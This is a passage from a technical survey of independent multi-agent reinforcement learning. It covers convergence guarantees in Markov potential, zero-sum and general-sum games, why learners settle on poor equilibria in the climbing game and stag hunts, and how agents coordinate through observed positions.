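It is hard to tell from the rewards in individual states whether a Markov game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states, in which agent A receives 2 per step in the first state and agent B receives 2 per step in the second. The game changes state if the agents' actions differ and stays in the same state if they match. Actions have no effect on rewards within a state, but the agents want to be in different states, so one always wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium.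 Every Markov potential game has at least one, so this game is not a Markov potential game.

Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state in which the agents' immediate interests are opposed. In another example, the agents play a zero-sum game in one state. At the next step, each receives the reward the other has just had, scaled up to offset discounting, so both earn the same discounted total over the two steps.

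### How fast gradient learners converge

Leonardos and colleagues analyse agents that take gradient steps simultaneously, then adjust the results to be valid probabilities. The gradient of Φ changes at a limited rate, so if the step size is small enough, each update raises Φ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance moved. Since Φ is bounded, the agents can't keep making large moves and must eventually make a small one. They are then close to a point where following the gradient brings no further improvement. By gradient domination, such a point is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

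With exact gradients, the agents reach an ε-approximate equilibrium within

T = 16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²]

updates, where S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions any agent has, and Φₘₐₓ bounds the potential. D measures how much more often some policy can visit a state than play starts there. To halve the Nash gap, the bound requires four times as many updates.

The bound is very loose for the hunters. Their game has four states, each with a starting probability of 25%, and a policy can spend at most 92.5% of its discounted time in any one of them, so D = 3.7. With γ = 0.9 and Φₘₐₓ = 10, reaching a gap of 0.1 could take about 300 billion updates, though in practice the hunters would probably need far fewer. The theorem is useful because the bound grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and with the number of actions per agent instead of the number of joint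 actions.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, changed the update to speed up learning in rarely visited states. In the standard update, the gradient for a state is proportional to how often the agents visit it. Their version removes this factor and moves each agent's probabilities in proportion to the average values of its actions. For common-payoff games, the number of updates is then at most a constant times

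κAn / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²],

where κ is no larger than D. For the hunters this is about 15 million times the constant, which the theorem doesn't specify. The number of states no longer appears explicitly, so the result can also cover very large games.

Agents that estimate gradients from experience need more data. They must also keep trying every action with some small probability, or the estimates can become extremely noisy. Leonardos and colleagues' bound on the data needed grows as 1/ε⁶. Ding, Wei and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε⁵, assuming that the average value of an agent's actions is a linear function of known features. With their bound, halving the gap ε takes 32 times as much data instead of 64.

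These results guarantee only that at least one of the joint policies produced during learning is an approximate equilibrium. An agent that sees only its own experience may not be able to tell which one. The agents in Ding, Wei and colleagues' work also have to follow a common schedule, in which all agents keep their policies fixed for a batch of episodes before they all update.

### Learning values faster than policies

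Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, dispense with the common schedule. Their agents observe the state and their own actions and rewards, and needn't know that other agents exist. Each agent keeps a table of action values and updates it after every step:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α[rᵢ + γ Σ πᵢ(a′ | s′) Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)].

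The agent then moves its policy in state s a fraction β of the way towards the action with the highest estimated value. It also sometimes chooses an action at random, so that it keeps learning about every action.

The step size β shrinks faster than α. In one of the paper's schedules, α = 1/√n and β = 1/n after n visits, so after 10,000 visits α is 0.01 and β is 0.0001. Policies therefore change slowly enough for each agent's value estimates to adjust to the others' current behaviour. This addresses non-stationarity by making the environment almost stationary on the timescale at which agents learn values.

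With little enough random exploration, the policies eventually stay in a region where the potential is at least as high as at the worst ε-approximate equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to an equilibrium, because the policies can leave the set of approximate equilibria and return to it repeatedly. The theorem gives no rate for reaching the region.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence to approximate equilibria under the extra assumption that, for small ε, the approximate equilibria are exactly the policies whose potential exceeds some threshold. The hunters' game doesn't satisfy this assumption. The coin-tossers are in equilibrium with a value of 5, but some pairs with a value of 7 are not, so any threshold low enough to include the coin-tossers also includes those pairs.

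The theorem also requires that any state can follow any other in a single step, whatever the agents do. The hunters' moves always succeed, so their game would qualify only if each move sometimes failed. In a simulated common-payoff game, four travellers chose between two roads and all received the same reward. Their policies came close to an equilibrium within 100,000 steps.

### Zero-sum games

Two players with opposed interests have no common function to climb. Consider the version of the hunt in which the first hunter wants company and the second wants to be alone. If they finish a step on the left with probabilities 0.5 + x and 0.5 + y, they meet with probability 0.5 + 2xy. The first hunter's gradient is 2y and the second's is −2x. After both take a gradient step of size η, their new positions x′ and y′ satisfy

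x′² + y′² = (1 + 4η²)(x² + y²).

Every update therefore takes them further from the equilibrium at x = y = 0. With η = 0.05, the distance doubles about every 139 updates, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

One solution is for the players to learn at different speeds. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) proved that policy gradient then converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum Markov games, using a finite number of samples. Each player observes only the state and its own actions and rewards. They also state that the difference in speeds is necessary.

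If the second hunter learns much faster, it stays close to a best response, which limits the first hunter's chance of company to 0.5 − |x|. This limit is highest at x = 0, so the slower hunter moves towards tossing a coin. With small steps and a speed ratio of 100 to 1, x ends up swinging between about −0.05 and 0.05, while y still swings across its whole range. In this example, only the slower hunter ends up with a policy close to equilibrium. The hunters could find the other half of the equilibrium by repeating the process with their speeds exchanged.

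In other methods, each agent updates its policy and its value estimates at different speeds. Sayin and colleagues published a method for zero-sum games in 2021 in which policies change quickly and value estimates slowly. While the value estimates barely change, the players face an almost fixed zero-sum game in each state and can learn to play it. The slow updates then use the results to improve the value estimates. Maheshwari and colleagues contrast this with their own method for potential games, which updates values quickly and policies slowly because their proof relies on accurate values to ensure that policy changes raise the potential.

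To choose its speeds this way, an agent would need to know what type of game it was in. Ding, Wei and colleagues avoid this requirement with an "optimistic" method, which takes two gradient steps per update and smooths the value estimates over time. It works in both common-payoff and zero-sum games with two players. In each case the average Nash gap over T updates falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as many updates.

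### Agents that see only their own part of the state

The results for potential and zero-sum games assume that every agent sees the full state. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, extend the theory to some games where agents don't. Each agent has a local state that depends only on its own previous state and action, and its observations depend only on that state. The agents affect one another only through their rewards. Examples include transmitters that share a channel and robots that navigate towards a common goal.

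Because the best policy may depend on an agent's whole history, the agents use only their last m observations and the actions between them. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that what happened long ago soon stops mattering. More precisely, if two histories lead to different beliefs about the current state, the difference shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ρ with each new action and observation. In a game with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the shorter memory then changes values by at most

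4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1).

With H = 100 and ρ = 0.5, a window of 17 observations keeps this error below 0.62, out of a possible total reward of 100. But with two actions and two possible observations, there are 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) such windows.

The agents keep their policies fixed for a batch of episodes and estimate how their windows evolve and what rewards follow. Each then moves its policy part of the way towards the action that looks best. With high probability, one of the resulting joint policies is an ε-approximate equilibrium, even when agents may switch to policies that remember everything. The resources required don't grow exponentially with the number of agents. As ε shrinks, they grow quasi-polynomially, meaning faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

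The proof needs three more assumptions. The rewards at each step must have a potential. Every observation must be possible in every local state, which agents can ensure by adding noise to their own observations. Finally, the agents' policies during learning must visit the situations that their best responses would visit, which is difficult to check in advance.

The hunters' movements fit this model, because each hunter's side depends only on that hunter's own moves. Their observations fit only if neither can see the other. The theory therefore does not cover agents that coordinate by watching each other's positions.

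### General-sum games

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard, so no efficient learning method is likely to succeed in all such games. Independent learners might still reach a coarse correlated equilibrium on average. The usual way to show this is through regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned over T episodes with the best single policy in hindsight:

Regretᵢ = max Σ [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Vᵢ(π⁽ᵗ⁾)].

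The sum runs over episodes t, and the maximum is over policies πᵢ′. If every agent's regret is at most εT, then picking one of the T episodes at random and having all agents use their policies from that episode gives an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The joint policy in each episode is a product of the agents' individual policies, but the shared choice of episode correlates them. In games with one state, simple algorithms keep regret proportional to √T, so the average regret per episode falls towards zero as T grows.

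*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proved that this approach doesn't extend efficiently to Markov games. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee low regret to both agents in every two-player game when the agents use memoryless policies. With three players, a similar result holds for policies with memory, under a slightly stronger assumption. If the game is unknown, the number of queries needed to learn about it grows exponentially with the number of players, even with unlimited computing power.

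These limits apply even if a central algorithm that knows every agent's reward chooses the whole sequence of product policies, so a lack of communication during learning doesn't cause the difficulty.

For two players, the proof starts with any one-step game and repeats it many times within an episode, so that the players can see each other's past moves. Suppose a method found a low-regret sequence of product policies, and a signal picked one episode's policies at random. One player could watch the other's first few moves, work out roughly which policies were in use, and play a best response for the rest of the episode. Because regret is low, neither player would gain much by doing this, so at some point in the sequence the players' action probabilities must form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-step game. A fast method for achieving low regret would then also find Nash equilibria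 quickly.

The deviating player needs memory to identify the policies. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that achieves low regret when the comparison is only with memoryless policies.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, shows that even coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute in discounted games if the joint policy must be memoryless and the same at every time step. This holds for two players who take turns. Only one player acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous choices to correlate, and any memoryless joint policy is a product of the players' individual policies. A coarse correlated equilibrium in such policies is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

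### What V-learning achieves

Agents can still learn coarse correlated equilibria efficiently if they share a source of randomness. In V-learning, which several groups developed around 2021, each agent first learns only from its own experience. According to Foster and colleagues, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the number of steps, the number of states and the largest number of actions any agent has, divided by ε². It doesn't depend on the number of joint actions.

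After learning, the agents combine their past policies into a new joint policy. They use shared random bits to choose which earlier episodes to draw on, so that their choices match. The new policy is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by deviating, even with a policy that uses memory.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results. The policies the agents use while learning need not have low regret, and the final joint policy can be a mixture of a very large number of product policies. Without the shared random bits, the agents would draw their policies separately, and the result might not be an equilibrium of any kind.

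### Games that are nearly potential games

Learners can also get close to a Nash equilibrium if a general-sum game is nearly a potential game. Suppose that whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in some function Φ differs from the change in that agent's value by at most κ. Let the agents take turns, and let each change its policy only if it can gain more than κ + δ. Every change then raises Φ by more than δ. Since Φ is bounded, the changes must stop, and the Nash gap is then at most κ + δ.

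For example, suppose one hunter also receives a bonus of between 0 and 0.01 per step that depends on where both hunters stand. With γ = 0.9, the bonus is worth at most 0.1 in total, so the value of the shared reward can serve as Φ with κ = 0.1. If δ is also 0.1, the hunters stop after at most 100 changes, with a gap of no more than 0.2.

When agents update their policies at the same time, they need to take smaller steps, and proving that they reach an equilibrium requires more care. Jordan and Kamgarpour's game is an example, because limiting the agents' memories to a finite window leaves only an approximate potential. The resulting error affects every update, but longer windows can make it as small as needed.

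### Guarantees by type of game

| Game class | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Common-payoff, full or partial observation | Same updates as central gradient learning over product policies, which may stop at a local optimum | Separate parameters; all agents update after the same episodes |
| Markov potential, exact gradients | An ε-approximate Nash equilibrium within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε² | Full observation; tabular policies; every state possible at the start |
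| Markov potential, sampled gradients | The same, with data proportional to 1/ε⁵ or 1/ε⁶ | As above, plus continued exploration; the 1/ε⁵ bound also needs linear action values and a common schedule |
| Markov potential, no common schedule | Potential at least as high as at the worst ε-approximate equilibrium; no rate | Values learned faster than policies; any state can follow any other |
| Nearly potential, agents taking turns | Nash gap of at most κ + δ | Agents can find changes that gain more than κ + δ |
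| Two-player zero-sum | Convergence to an equilibrium from finitely many samples | One player learns much more slowly than the other |
| Two-player, either common-payoff or zero-sum | Average Nash gap falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6) | Full observation; optimistic updates with smoothed values |
| Partially observed potential, separate local states | An ε-approximate Nash equilibrium at quasi-polynomial cost | Old information soon stops mattering; noisy observations; good coverage during learning |
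| General-sum, with V-learning | An ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomially many episodes | Shared random bits after learning |
| General-sum, product policies only | No efficient method guarantees low regret in every game | PPAD problems have no efficient algorithm |

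## Why independent learners settle on poor equilibria

A guarantee that independent learners converge to an equilibrium does not determine which one they reach. Game theorists call this question equilibrium selection. The answer hardly matters in the hunters' game, where always meeting on the left is worth as much as always meeting on the right. In other games some equilibria are much worse than others, and independent learners often settle on a poor one even when they all receive the same reward.

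Independent learners settle on poor equilibria mainly because each agent estimates an action's value from its average payoff against its partner's current behaviour. Early in training, the partner is mostly exploring.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998) illustrated the problem with the climbing game. Two agents each choose a, b or c once, and both receive the number in the table:

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b | Agent 2 chooses c |
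|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 chooses c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best equilibrium is for both to choose a. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose b. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, work out what agent 1 would learn from a partner that chooses uniformly at random:

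- a averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- b averages (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- c averages (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

The action in the best pair looks worst. Agent 2 also does best with c, which earns an average of 3.67 against a random partner, so both agents start to favour c.

The agents' next choices depend on how much they still explore. Suppose each agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε. If agent 2 prefers c, agent 1 averages 6 − 35ε/3 from b and 5 − 10ε/3 from c, so it switches to b once ε is below 0.12. Agent 2 then averages 7 − 44ε/3 from b and 6 − 7ε/3 from c, so it also switches to b once ε is below about 0.08. The payoff rises from 5 to 6 to 7 and stops there, because an agent that tried a alone would usually receive −30.

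In this problem, known as relative overgeneralisation, learners prefer an action that gives a tolerable reward against many partner actions to one that gives a very high reward against only one. *Deep Maximum Q-Learning* (Dam, 2022) traces the name to work by Panait, Luke and Wiegand in 2006.

If the agents already preferred a, they could keep it despite a lot of exploration. Agent 2 would average

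11(1 − 2ε/3) − 30(ε/3) = 11 − 52ε/3

from a, and 6(ε/3) + 5(ε/3) = 11ε/3 from c. Its preference flips when these are equal, at ε = 11/21, or about 0.52. Agent 1's flips at 0.58. But learners that start with random choices are at ε = 1, where a looks bad, and by the time they explore less they have stopped preferring it.

More severe penalties lower the limit. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, both agents receive 10 if both choose a or both choose c, 2 if both choose b, and a penalty k if one chooses a and the other c. Every other pair of actions gives both agents 0. With k = −100, an agent whose partner prefers a will switch from a to b if ε exceeds about 0.25.

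Having more actions also makes the problem worse. In Dam's example, two hunters stand next to their prey. They share a reward r if both try to catch it and lose p if only one does. With four actions each and a partner that acts at random, catching looks worse than the alternatives if p > r/2. With six actions, it looks worse if p > r/4, because a random partner helps less often.

### The stag hunt

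The same thing can happen when agents have separate rewards. In the standard stag hunt, unlike in the running example, a hunter can catch a hare without help. Each hunter receives a if both hunt stag and d if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare receives b and the one hunting stag receives c, where a > b ≥ d > c.

If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns qa + (1 − q)c on average, and hunting hare earns qb + (1 − q)d. Stag is the better choice when

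q > (d − c) / [(a − b) + (d − c)].

The right-hand side is the threshold q\*. It is high if a hunter loses a lot by hunting stag alone and gains little by joining a partner who hunts stag.

The equilibrium in which both hunt stag is payoff-dominant, because it gives each hunter the highest payoff. The equilibrium in which both hunt hare is risk-dominant if q\* is above one half, which means that hare is the better choice against a partner who chooses stag or hare with equal probability. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that simple learners with some persistent randomness may end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium, and attributes this to the loss they suffer when a partner deviates.

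In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied policy gradient in a stag hunt with a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1, while lowering c from −5 to −100. If the hunters choose stag with probabilities x and y, the first hunter's gradient is proportional to y − q\* and the second's to x − q\*. Both probabilities therefore fall to zero when they start below the threshold q\*. Tang and colleagues prove that if x and y start uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is at most 1 − q\*².

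The true chance is much lower. With small steps, x + y moves away from 2q\*, so the hunters end up hunting stag only if x + y starts above 2q\*. When q\* is above one half, this happens with probability 2(1 − q\*)².

| Payoff c for hunting stag alone | Threshold q\* | Upper bound on reaching stag | Chance with small, exact gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.4% |
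| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues also trained PPO on these four games, with ten seeds each. It rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as c fell. PPO's updates differ from plain gradient steps, so the percentages in the table are only a rough guide to its behaviour.

### Stag hunts on a grid

Hunting stag on a grid takes a sequence of moves instead of a single choice. In *AllenAct*, Weihs, Salvador and colleagues (2020) trained two agents on a five-by-five map with one stag and two plants. An agent received 1 for reaching a plant, 5 for reaching the stag together with its partner, and a penalty g for reaching the stag alone. The stag moved towards the nearest agent.

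The agents learned to hunt the stag when g was 0.5, 1 or 2, but gathered plants when it was 3. Their average reward was 124.7 with g = 0.5 and 57.0 with g = 3. If we treat the task as a one-step stag hunt with a = 5, b = d = 1 and c = −g, the threshold is (1 + g)/(5 + g). This is 0.43 for g = 2 and 0.5 for g = 3, so the agents switched to plants at about the point where hare would become risk-dominant. The match may be partly luck, since the grid game has many steps. The agents also shared most of their network, so they were not fully independent learners.

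The one-step prediction failed in Yasir, Howes and colleagues' *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024). Their agents used IPPO without shared parameters on a similar grid. Each received 25 for a joint hunt, 2 for foraging and −1 for meeting the stag alone, and an episode ended once both had received a reward. In a one-step game with these payoffs, hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts with a probability above only 3/26, or about 0.115.

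The team trained agents in eight versions of the task, which differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places and whether the stag approached the agents or moved at random. When the stag approached, the agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In three of the four versions where it moved at random, they almost always foraged, and their combined reward was about 4 instead of the 50 they would get from a joint hunt. Longer training and different settings did not help.

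With these payoffs, hunting is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, although Yasir and colleagues call mutual foraging risk-dominant. A more likely explanation is that untrained agents almost never reached a randomly moving stag at the same moment. The relevant probability is that of the partner arriving at the same time, which can be far below 11.5% even if the partner is willing to hunt.

Neither the product form nor separate learning seems to be the main cause. A central PPO policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward also did poorly in the same three versions. The agents could also learn to do better. After a first stage of training in which foraging gave no reward and each step carried a penalty of 0.5, they returned to the original rewards and kept hunting often enough to receive between 8 and 15 each, compared with about 2 before.

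### Exploring less over time

If a partner's exploration makes good actions look bad, one remedy is to explore less as training proceeds. Matignon and colleagues tested this on the penalty game with k = −100, using Q-learning with softmax, which makes all actions about equally likely at high temperatures. They started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds.

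| Factor per round | Runs that reached a best pair |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

With a factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 after about 80 rounds, before the agents have learned much. With 0.998, it is still about 12 at the end, so choices remain quite random. A good schedule therefore depends on details of the task that a designer may not know. Even a good schedule may not be enough. With the best one the team found, Q-learning reached the best pair in only 16% of runs of the climbing game.

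Each agent must explore less in a larger team, because the chance that at least one agent is exploring grows with team size. If n agents each explore independently with probability ε, this chance is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05, it is about 10% for two agents and 40% for ten. Agents could instead explore at the same times, but this requires a shared schedule.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which independent learners choose an equilibrium worth 3 over one worth 4 because it is more robust to a partner's mistakes. The learners estimate their average payoffs correctly, but those averages are higher for the worse equilibrium. The paper argues that if agents never stop exploring, more data or a larger network won't lead them to the better one.

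### Giving less weight to low payoffs

Other remedies change how an agent learns from disappointing results. Each agent still learns and acts separately, so the joint policy remains a product.

An optimistic agent assumes that low payoffs come from its partner's exploration and ignores them. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, an estimate can rise but never fall:

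Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)].

In the climbing game, the estimate for action a rises to 11 the first time both agents play a together, and later penalties don't lower it. Each agent also keeps its current choice until it finds a better one, which settles ties between equally good pairs of actions. The method provably finds an optimal joint policy in common-payoff games with deterministic rewards and transitions.

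Optimistic learning fails when rewards are noisy, because the agent mistakes good luck for a good action. In one version of the climbing game, two agents that both choose b receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 7. An optimistic agent records 14 for b and prefers it to a. The agent also assumes that its partner wants the same outcome, so optimism is unsuitable against an opponent who will choose the least favourable reply.

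Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise. An agent moves its estimate by a fraction α of the difference when a result is better than expected, and by a smaller fraction β when it is worse. With small steps, the estimate settles where the upward and downward changes balance. For agent 1's action a in the original climbing game, against a random partner, this means

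α(11 − Q) = β[Q + (Q + 30)].

With β = α/10, Q is 6.7 for a and 4.2 for c, so agent 1 now prefers a. Agent 2 also prefers a if β is less than α/7. In the noisy version, both agents rank a first only if β/α is between about 0.07 and 0.14. If the ratio is higher, penalties still make them avoid a, and if it is lower, the occasional reward of 14 misleads them.

Recursive FMQ, another method by Matignon and colleagues, adjusts the optimism automatically. It keeps both the average and the highest payoff for each action, and gives the highest more weight if it occurs often. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the best pair, out of 500 for each entry:

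| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | One noisy payoff | All payoffs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Recursive FMQ works only in games with one state. The other algorithms can handle games with more states, and Matignon and colleagues tested them on a version of Boutilier's game in which the safe branch gave a reward of 7 and a mismatch on the risky branch gave a penalty of 100. Ordinary Q-learning found the best outcome in 6% of runs, while distributed and hysteretic Q-learning found it in every run. When the safe branch instead gave a reward of 14 or 0 at random, the success rate fell to 0% for distributed Q-learning and 39% for hysteretic Q-learning.

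Lenient learning reduces an agent's optimism over time. The agent ignores most low payoffs from an action at first, then takes more of them into account each time it selects the action. This assumes that early failures come mainly from exploration and that later averages are reliable. The designer must set schedules for both leniency and exploration, and the best choice for each depends on the other. Matignon and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because it was too hard to tune.

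Optimism can be unstable with neural networks, because an accidental overestimate would never come down. Dam's method stores the highest recent estimates for groups of similar situations and lets them decay. It overcame relative overgeneralisation in simulated hunting tasks, including some with partial observation, but it depends on a good rule for grouping situations.

### Training on different rewards

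Reward randomisation changes the game's rewards but keeps the same learning rule. Tang and colleagues train pairs of agents on many versions of a game with random rewards, test each pair on the original game, and keep the best. They then train that pair further on the original rewards, because it may not be in equilibrium there.

For any one-step stag hunt, training on N versions with payoffs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 provably produces a stag-hunting pair with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. With ten versions, this lower bound is about 99.4%, but ten random restarts of policy gradient in the original game with c = −100 would succeed at most 18% of the time.

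The method was also tested on grid games. In Monster-Hunt, two agents earn 5 each for catching a monster together. An agent earns 2 for eating an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. Ordinary policy gradient did much worse than reward randomisation, even with bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states or with a reward shared by both agents. Sharing the reward removes any conflict of interest, but the team is still penalised when one agent meets the monster alone.

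In Escalation, two agents each earn 1 for every time step they stand together on a lit square that keeps moving. An agent that steps onto the square alone receives a penalty that grows with how long the two have cooperated. Training without the penalty was enough to produce the best strategy.

Reward randomisation requires someone who can change both agents' rewards during training and choose the final policies as a pair. It also works best when only a few numbers describe the rewards, such as the values of a monster and an apple, because random draws of many numbers might rarely produce a helpful combination.

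### Taking the partner's learning into account

An agent can also change its partner's behaviour by anticipating how the partner will learn. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) studies Meta-MAPG, which adds a term to each agent's gradient for the effect of its current policy on its partner's next updates. The policies remain separate, but the agents are no longer independent learners, because calculating this term requires a model of how the partner learns.

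In a tabular stag hunt started from 441 combinations of policies, ordinary policy gradient reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of them and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 8% of runs ended in cooperation with ordinary policy gradient and 37% with Meta-MAPG. A version of Meta-MAPG that anticipated only an agent's own learning did no better than ordinary policy gradient in either game.

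The added term can also make learning stop at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game, so the paper proposes phasing the term out. The theory guarantees an improvement only if the term points towards the desired equilibrium. The results with neural networks were weak. In a cooking game that required coordination, the median score was zero for every method, and a single run accounted for most of the apparent benefit.

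### Averse to risk

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) shows that being more cautious when partners are unpredictable can make cooperation harder. In its stag hunt, hunting stag yields 5 if the partner also hunts stag and −5 if not, while hunting hare always yields 2, so stag has the higher average payoff only when the partner hunts stag with probability above 0.7. If that probability is 0.8, stag averages 3, with a standard deviation of 4. An agent that subtracts half the standard deviation from the average values stag at only 1 and chooses hare.

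Ganguly and colleagues suggest making smaller updates after hunting stag when the partner's behaviour is hard to predict, without penalising risk in the payoffs. Their experiments provide little support for this. They had the partner choose its strategy at random at every step instead of learning, and they call the same setting risk-averse in their theory and risk-seeking in their results. They also argue that optimistic and hysteretic methods find cooperation but fail to keep it when partners vary, though they did not test those methods.

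*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a clearer effect in a multi-step stag hunt. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. When a partner began to deviate at random, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply and the hare hunters' barely changed. The lower-payoff equilibrium may therefore be a reasonable choice for agents with unreliable partners.

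## Coordination through observed partner positions

An agent can't see the action its partner is choosing, but it can often see where the partner's earlier actions have led. If one hunter has just crossed the field, the other can respond at the next step. So agents that draw every action independently can still behave in strongly correlated ways over time.

### How correlation builds up

A trajectory is a sequence of states and joint actions. If two agents see the state and use memoryless policies, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for every step t, by

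π₁(a₁ₜ | sₜ) × π₂(a₂ₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

At each step the joint policy is the product of the agents' individual policies. But the state sₜ results from both agents' earlier actions, so each agent's choice at step t can depend on what the other did before.

Suppose that when the two hunters are apart, each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch sides, and that once they are together, both stay put. They meet if exactly one switches and remain apart otherwise. The chance that they are still apart halves at every step, so it is about 3% after five steps and 0.1% after ten.

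Either hunter may be the one that moves, so they are equally likely to end up on the left or the right. The final side is random, but it is the same for both. Two separate policies could not produce this result in a single step, because a fair choice between two meeting places has a total correlation of 1 bit. The table shows how the correlation between the hunters' positions grows from their usual random starts:

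| Moves so far | Chance that the hunters are apart | Total correlation of their positions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.99 |

Each hunter is on the left half the time in every row. Given the current state, the total correlation of their actions is always zero. The correlation between their positions comes from earlier coin tosses, whose results both hunters can see on the field. In Diamond Attention, agents had to broadcast random numbers to produce this kind of correlation, but here the hunters' own movements are enough.

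### What the coin tosses cost

The coin-tossing rule is a Nash equilibrium. When the hunters are apart, a hunter whose partner tosses a fair coin has a 50% chance of meeting that partner by staying and the same chance by switching. When they are together, the partner stays, so staying is the best response.

Let V be the value when the hunters are apart. With probability 0.5 they meet at this step and catch a stag at every step from now on, which is worth 10. Otherwise they face the same problem one step later. So

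V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9V,

which gives V = 9.09. If one hunter always moved and the other always stayed, the value would be 10. We can also consider a hunt that ends at the first meeting, with a single reward of 1 that arrives one step after the decisive move. Then V = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5V), so V = 0.818, compared with 0.9 if one hunter always moved.

The hunters lose time because they have no convention about who should move, not because their joint policy has a product form. Even identical hunters could avoid the loss if both followed the rule "go to the right". Tossing coins is useful when the agents have not agreed on such a rule or have no common names for the two sides.

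### Precedents and coordination

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied coordination in repeated games between players with identical preferences. When there are several equilibria, players don't know how their partners will respond, which limits how well they can coordinate. Once they succeed, they can use the result as a precedent and repeat it. Crawford and Haller show that optimal play of this kind is consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players choose best responses after every possible history. In some of their examples, players sometimes start with an action that is worse than an alternative whatever the partner does, to try to create a useful precedent.

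Positions can create precedents even when the players have failed to meet. Suppose the field has three places instead of two, and a hunter can reach any of them in one step. If the two hunters are in different places, only one place is empty, and both can go there and meet at the next step without randomising. The third place makes the task easier for identical hunters because both can identify the same empty place.

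Craig Boutilier studied coordination in Markov games with common payoffs. As Fu and colleagues note, his 1996 approach assumes that the agents know all the optimal solutions in advance. They still have to settle on the same one, for example by choosing at random until they succeed and then repeating what worked.

In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999), Boutilier pointed out that the value of a state depends on how well the agents can coordinate there. His method adds the progress of their coordination to the state, so agents can decide whether a state that requires coordination is worth entering.

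His game with a safe branch and a risky one shows why this matters. Suppose the team plays the game repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.9 per round. Taking the safe branch every time is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Alternatively, the agents can take the risky branch and toss coins until their actions match, then repeat the matching action forever. The value U of this plan satisfies

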